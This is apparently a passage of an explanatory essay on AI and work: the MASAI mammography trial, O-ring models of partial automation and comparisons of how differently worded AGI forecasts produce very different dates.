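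The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. They include cancers that the radiologists overlooked and fast-growing ones that weren't yet visible. The trial was designed to show that the AI system was no more than 20% worse on this measure. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the cancers found at screening from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the interval cancers from HealthDay (2026), and the last two rows from epocrates.

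| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI system found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings. The reduction is this large because about 90% of the women needed one reading instead of two, an average of 1.1 readings per woman. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes clear that the detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 given in some accounts come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

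The benefit to patients is less certain than the saving in work. The rates imply that radiologists found about 75 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening without AI. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, but others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Further rounds of screening should help to tell these two kinds apart.

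The trial also tested one program, with fairly experienced radiologists, in one country. Results from ordinary screening programmes are encouraging, though neither comparison below was randomised. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while reading work fell by a third. Among 463,094 women in Germany, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

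MASAI makes a strong case for dropping most second readings, but it doesn't show that a screening programme can do without radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing full replacement. AI and one radiologist together found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about as many as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04). Even if AI read the mammograms alone, a person would still have to examine the women called back, take the biopsies, and tell some of them that they have cancer.

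If AI cut the time spent reading all scans, not just mammograms, by 44%, and reading took up 36% of radiologists' time, it would save roughly 16% of their hours. That is a lot of expensive labour, but less than the growth in American case loads since 2018.

### Why the last 20% of a job matters

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes production in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. He named it after the rubber seal that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the theory with a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps of a recipe. Economists call such tasks complements because doing one well makes the others more valuable.

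Suppose every case requires both reading and other work, such as talking to the patient's doctor. A worker finishes 100 cases in a 40-hour week, spending 32 hours on reading and 8 on the other work. If software takes over all the reading, the worker can spend all 40 hours on the other work and finish 500 cases. Automating 80% of the hours multiplies output by five, but a faster program can't raise it further, because each case still needs almost five minutes of human work.

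In general, if software takes over a share s of the hours, output per worker can rise by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Automating the last few percent of the work makes a large difference. The remaining human work limits the overall gain to 5 times when AI does 80% of the work and 20 times when it does 95%, and at 100% human work no longer sets a limit.

The effect on jobs depends on demand. If each worker can handle five times as many cases, the employer needs only one worker in five when demand stays the same, but keeps everyone if demand also grows fivefold. For radiologists who spend 36% of their time reading scans, free and perfect software would let each handle at most 1.56 times as many cases. Case loads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. At that pace, demand would take about 14 years to grow by a factor of 1.56, enough to absorb the complete automation of image reading. If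 automation came suddenly, people could still lose their jobs before demand caught up.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) looks at quality instead of quantity. Its model multiplies the qualities of a worker's tasks together, and a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend more time on the others. For example, suppose there are two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Half a day on each gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine that does one task at a quality of 0.4 does it worse than the worker did, but it raises the total to 0.4 because the worker can spend the full day on the other task. A machine with a quality below 0.25 would lower the total, so an employer may ignore a steadily improving machine for years and then adopt it all at once.

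Gans and Goldfarb also show that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. Radiologists' pay is consistent with this, though a shortage of radiologists would explain it just as well. Gans and Goldfarb criticise the common method of estimating how "exposed" a job is by averaging over its tasks. In their model, this method overstates how many workers will lose their jobs, because job losses depend on which tasks remain as bottlenecks.

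*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole economy and calls the bottlenecks weak links. In such a model, unlimited free software would make America only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of its GDP. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will speed up greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

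Not everyone finds this reassuring or plausible. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040 with AI developers' expectation of large effects within years. Much depends on how long people remain better than machines at the remaining tasks, which can't be worked out from the arithmetic of weak links. The gains may also arrive in jumps. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, AI carries out runs of neighbouring steps without human involvement in between. If a person has to do the middle step of five, the AI does two short runs, with one handover to the person and another back. Once the AI can do the middle step, both handovers disappear.

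For radiology, such a jump would probably require a model that can read any scan and write the whole report. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on assessing medical devices that use generative AI by their competence, somewhat as examiners assess doctors. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI becomes "sort of AGI". He seems to mean a system that can do every task in a job, a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

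### Is radiology typical?

Radiology is unusually well protected by licences, payment rules, long training and a growing number of patients. Content moderation has much less protection. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of the moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. These decisions are numerous and similar, each mistake does the company little harm, and users don't ask for more moderation when it gets cheaper.

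Programming is a better test, since programmers need no licence and AI is very good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads didn't rise to match. This looks like a weak link, since somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If the formula above applied and coding had become 2.8 times as fast, a 30% rise in releases would mean that writing code had been only about 36% of the work. This estimate is rough, because 180% is the largest effect in the study and programmers may also have put more code into each release. The flat downloads suggest that people may also not want much more software, a limit on demand that radiology hasn't reached yet.

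Surveys of companies show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own answers, and "any effect" could mean a tiny saving or a huge one, so profits may have grown at firms that were already counted. Still, if agents were replacing large numbers of employees, more firms would probably have reported an effect on profit.

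In an August 2026 update of their study of American employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they also found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap fits the O-ring model if beginners mostly do the tasks that AI now does, while experienced staff do the rest. That would also explain why total employment has hardly changed, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

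The cause is still in dispute. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would have hit young programmers hard even without ChatGPT. Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs can't fully separate these causes, because the most exposed jobs are concentrated in the industries that had hired too fast. Comparing early and late adopters of agents among similar firms in the same industry would be more informative. If AI is responsible, the early adopters should have cut back on beginners first.

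## Forecasting questions: how the definition moves the date

In autumn 2026, the published forecasts for general or human-level AI ranged from 2027 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of this range exists because they were answering different questions. Readers can easily take a predicted year as the year for whatever they mean by AGI. Hinton made the same mistake when he predicted when machines would read scans, then gave advice about a whole profession.

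### Metaculus's two questions, line by line

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions about AGI. One is when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other is when someone will announce the first "general" one. For each question, a single system has to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
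| Conversation | A Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | The Winograd Schema Challenge: working out what a pronoun refers to in a tricky sentence | An average of 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
| Mathematics or coding | The 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, read from images | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first answer |
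| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari with a robot, from written instructions |

Current systems have probably passed most of the weaker tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a count that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, posted in February. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the video game. The question requires one system to pass every test, but this is probably a small obstacle because newer models are better than these three. A larger obstacle is the requirement that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train their models on much of the public internet and rarely say exactly what they used, so a model could get every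 SAT question right and still not qualify.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. But those games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps.

For the stronger question, the knowledge test is almost certainly within reach, because Astra answers more than half of the much harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The coding test probably is too. The two-hour conversation is harder to assess, because a judge could identify the machine by asking for something that developers train their models to refuse. Passing would also require a company to build a system that pretends to be human, which companies might never choose to do. The Ferrari test looks furthest off, given that Google's robot screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time.

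The full criteria, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, require less reliability than they seem to. The system must "reliably" pass the Turing test, but a single demonstration counts as proof, both for that test and for the robot's task. A company whose robot assembled the car correctly in one attempt out of five would have an 89% chance of filming at least one success in ten attempts.

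A credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria would also settle the question, as would a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. Brockman's remarks about Astra don't qualify, because he didn't mention any of these tests.

The criteria have also changed. Manifold's version requires a 90% average on the knowledge test and at least 75% in every subject. A March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the average, so a system could now do badly in one subject and still pass.

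Neither question requires a system to work alone for days. The closest requirement is that a robot assemble the car autonomously. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the stronger definition both too strict and too lax, because it excludes a system that could do any remote job but couldn't control a robot, while a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs or contribute to scientific research.

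### How the medians moved

In January 2020, a user called Anthony posted the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* These are the median forecasts on four dates in the past year.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
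| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by ten months. The models improved a great deal over that period, so slower progress is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps forecasters had begun to doubt that anyone would run these old tests exactly as written. Both dates then became much earlier in the three months that included Astra's release.

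By late October, the forecasters put a 25% chance on weakly general AI by 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. They could do this because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the system, even if nobody recognises until later that it qualifies.

Another Metaculus forecast shows how little a reader can infer from the labels. Its median time from weakly general AI to superintelligence is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence at roughly January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. The estimate is rough because fewer people answered the superintelligence question and medians don't add exactly. But if forecasters do expect superintelligence first, a plausible reason is that the general AI question requires a robot to assemble a model car.

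### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading journals or conferences. The survey included questions about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

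The combined forecast gave the first milestone a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, 2027 and 2037.

The 69-year gap is very hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of fitting the others together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. The milestone for occupations should therefore come no later than the one for tasks, and it could come earlier, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

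The answers about single occupations are just as odd. According to 80,000 Hours, respondents to the same survey gave machines a 25% chance of doing every task by the early 2030s but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. AI research involves only some of those tasks, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

One possible explanation is that researchers expect people to keep some jobs even after machines can do them better. 80,000 Hours gives the example of priests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) goes further and describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues asked when occupations would become *automatable*. For both milestones, they told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being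 human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway and so answered a different question from the one they were asked.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They point out that the two milestones seem to be the same or nearly the same event, which would make the difference an effect of framing. The questionnaires also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after respondents had estimated dates for several specific ones, which may have made them think of the hardest jobs to automate. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but having different respondents can't explain a 69-year difference between large groups from the same field.

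In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers expect society to have AI that is better than people at everything and then "sit on that for several generations". Throughout that time, machines would be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people. This makes the late date for occupations hard to take literally, though it doesn't show that the early date for tasks is right.

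AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The new dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

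The gap is narrowing because the later date is falling faster, but it is still far too large for two milestones that should be almost the same. According to Portfolio, the researchers again say the reason is unclear and that differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take part, and about 10% replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts samples. The answers also predate almost all the systems described so far, including Claude Opus 4.5, π0.7 and Astra.

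Researchers have been too cautious about some nearer milestones. In 2022 they thought AI would be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it in 2023. Such errors are a reason to suspect that 2042 is too late, though predicting when AI will master one programming skill is very different from predicting when it will master every task.

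### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about a much more precise definition of AGI (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

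Panellists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Panellists then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, its overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. Combining medians like this is imprecise, but quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100.

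The definition requires a high level of skill, but AGI in this sense could exist without replacing many people. A system that met the definition could still fail at a tenth of the tasks in every job. If those tasks took a tenth of the hours, people would still have to do them, which would limit the gain in output to a factor of ten. The system would also be too expensive for most employers if it cost five times as much as a worker.

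The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which has a fixed definition. The median expert expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

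The median expert gave 2030 as the first year when an 80% horizon of eight hours would be at least as likely as not, while the median superforecaster gave 2028. Mythos's horizon is about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours, which would take about nine months to close even at the older trend of one doubling every 207 days. Progress could slow down, but someone who expects the eight-hour horizon only in 2030 has to assume a severe slowdown.

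### When AI can do all the coding

AI Futures, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls one of its main milestones an "automated coder" rather than AGI. This is an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff and do all of its programming. The milestone matters because such a system could speed up the development of its successors.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group describes a simple model for predicting when this will happen. It starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means no help, and an uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast. The model assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the level that corresponds to an automated coder, and D is the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, the wait is

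t = D · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimate for today's uplift is 2x, but the evidence varies widely. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April found an average of 4x.

If the true uplift is 1.04 instead of 2, the excess over 1 is 25 times smaller, and the automated coder arrives about 4.6 doublings later. If the true uplift is 4, the excess is three times larger, and the automated coder arrives about 1.6 doublings earlier. With a hypothetical doubling time of six months, these two estimates are about three years apart. Forecasters who agree on the definition, the growth rate and the target can still disagree by years, just because they don't know how much AI helps programmers now.

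The *AI 2027* project, in which Kokotajlo also took part, made an earlier forecast for a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder". According to 80,000 Hours, it gave this coder a roughly 25% chance of arriving in 2027.

### The forecasts side by side

The news site Cybernews used a loose definition when it surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026: an AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained to do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought such an AI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The survey is too small to support strong conclusions about the whole field, but it is a useful comparison.

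| Forecast | What must be general | How reliable | How autonomous | Body | Must workers actually be replaced? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews survey | A wide range of intellectual tasks | As good as a well-trained person | Not stated | No | No | 47% say now or within two years |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Conversation, pronouns, school maths, one game | One system has to pass each test | Plays a game alone | No | No | September 2027 |
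| AI Futures, automated coder | All coding at an AI company | Enough to replace the coding staff | Full, within coding | No | No, but it must be able to replace them | About 25% in 2027, for the earlier "superhuman coder" |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Conversation, exam subjects, coding, assembly | 90% on two tests, one success on the others | Assembles a model alone | Yes | No | November 2030 |
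| AI Impacts, every task | Every task | Better than human workers | Unaided | Yes, for physical tasks | No | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | Not stated separately | No | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Unaided | Yes, for physical work | No | 2098 |

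None of these forecasts is about workers losing their jobs, which is what many people want to know when they read a date for AGI. A smaller Metaculus question, on the share of the American population that will be in work five years after AGI, comes closer. The median forecast is 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% today. Only 28 people had answered, and half of the forecast's probability lies between 17.7% and 55.6%. The median implies a large fall in employment, but most of today's employment would remain five years after AGI.

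### Disagreement about progress

Comparing groups that answered the same question can show how much forecasters disagree about progress. 80,000 Hours does this for the stronger Metaculus definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of such a system by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. By October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by March 2028.

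These forecasts all used the same definition, so it can't explain why their dates range over about 20 years. Some of the range reflects new evidence, since the forecasts were made in different years and ChatGPT appeared between the first and the second. The range also partly reflects who chose to take part. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI.

Similar people also gave different answers when they were asked different questions. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents from the same conferences and journals were asked about either tasks or occupations, and the two groups' answers differed by 56 years. Progress can't explain this difference, because both groups were making predictions about the same technology at the same time.

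AI Impacts' forecast is 2042 and the Forecasting Research Institute's is 2050, even though the Institute's milestone is easier and should come first. A system that met AI Impacts' definition, by doing every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, would also have the skills that the Institute's definition requires. The definitions can't explain why the easier milestone is forecast at least eight years later, so the two groups must disagree about progress, unless the wording affected their answers.

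The Institute's panel gave the later date even though it is more recent by over a year, so the usual explanation, that newer forecasts are earlier because AI has improved, doesn't work either. Its date may be later partly because the Institute requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, and experts might take years to agree about a system that was already on sale.

A better survey would ask each person about several definitions and then show them their predicted dates in order. If someone predicted that AI would be able to do every occupation 56 years after it could do every task, the interviewer could ask why or let them change one of the dates. Researchers could then attribute the remaining gaps between one person's dates to the definitions, and disagreements between people about the same definition to their views about progress.

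### Whether AGI is worth forecasting

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the agent reliability tests, argue that reaching AGI would have no immediate consequences for businesses or governments. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and what it did. The effects of AI depend on how companies and institutions adopt it, which they expect to take decades. We can't infer much about those effects from a system meeting a definition that covers only abilities, and if the definition includes the effects, we will know that AGI has arrived only long afterwards.

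Radiology supports them, because the demand for radiologists kept growing even though software had been able to detect certain diseases in scans for years. The announcements about Astra support them too, since Brockman's use of the word AGI didn't require anyone to do anything differently the next day.

Their argument is weaker if AI can greatly accelerate AI research. The effects of an automated coder inside one company wouldn't depend on hospitals, banks and schools first changing how they work. Governments might then need to know in advance when an automated coder was likely to arrive. That is a good reason to forecast the automated coder but not AGI in general, because a system could do all of a company's coding and still not meet most of the other definitions in the table.

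One argument for keeping a single threshold is that laws and contracts sometimes need a definite point at which a duty begins or a right ends, as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once did. Aguilera Briones points out that nobody can apply such a clause until someone has defined the category, and that whoever defines it gains power over investment and regulation. If every company used its own milestone, each could choose one it had just reached or one it was sure not to reach soon.

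A fixed question also makes forecasts comparable over time. AI Impacts' median forecast for when AI could do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. If the researchers had updated the definition after each new model, nobody could tell how much of that 19-year shift came from the new wording.

These advantages come from keeping the criteria fixed and would remain if nobody called the threshold AGI. A contract can name a test and an independent examiner, and a survey can repeat the same question about tasks for decades. People making practical decisions would still need narrower forecasts. For example, a hospital planning its staff for 2033 would learn more from a forecast of how many scans software will be legally allowed to report on its own than from any date in the table.
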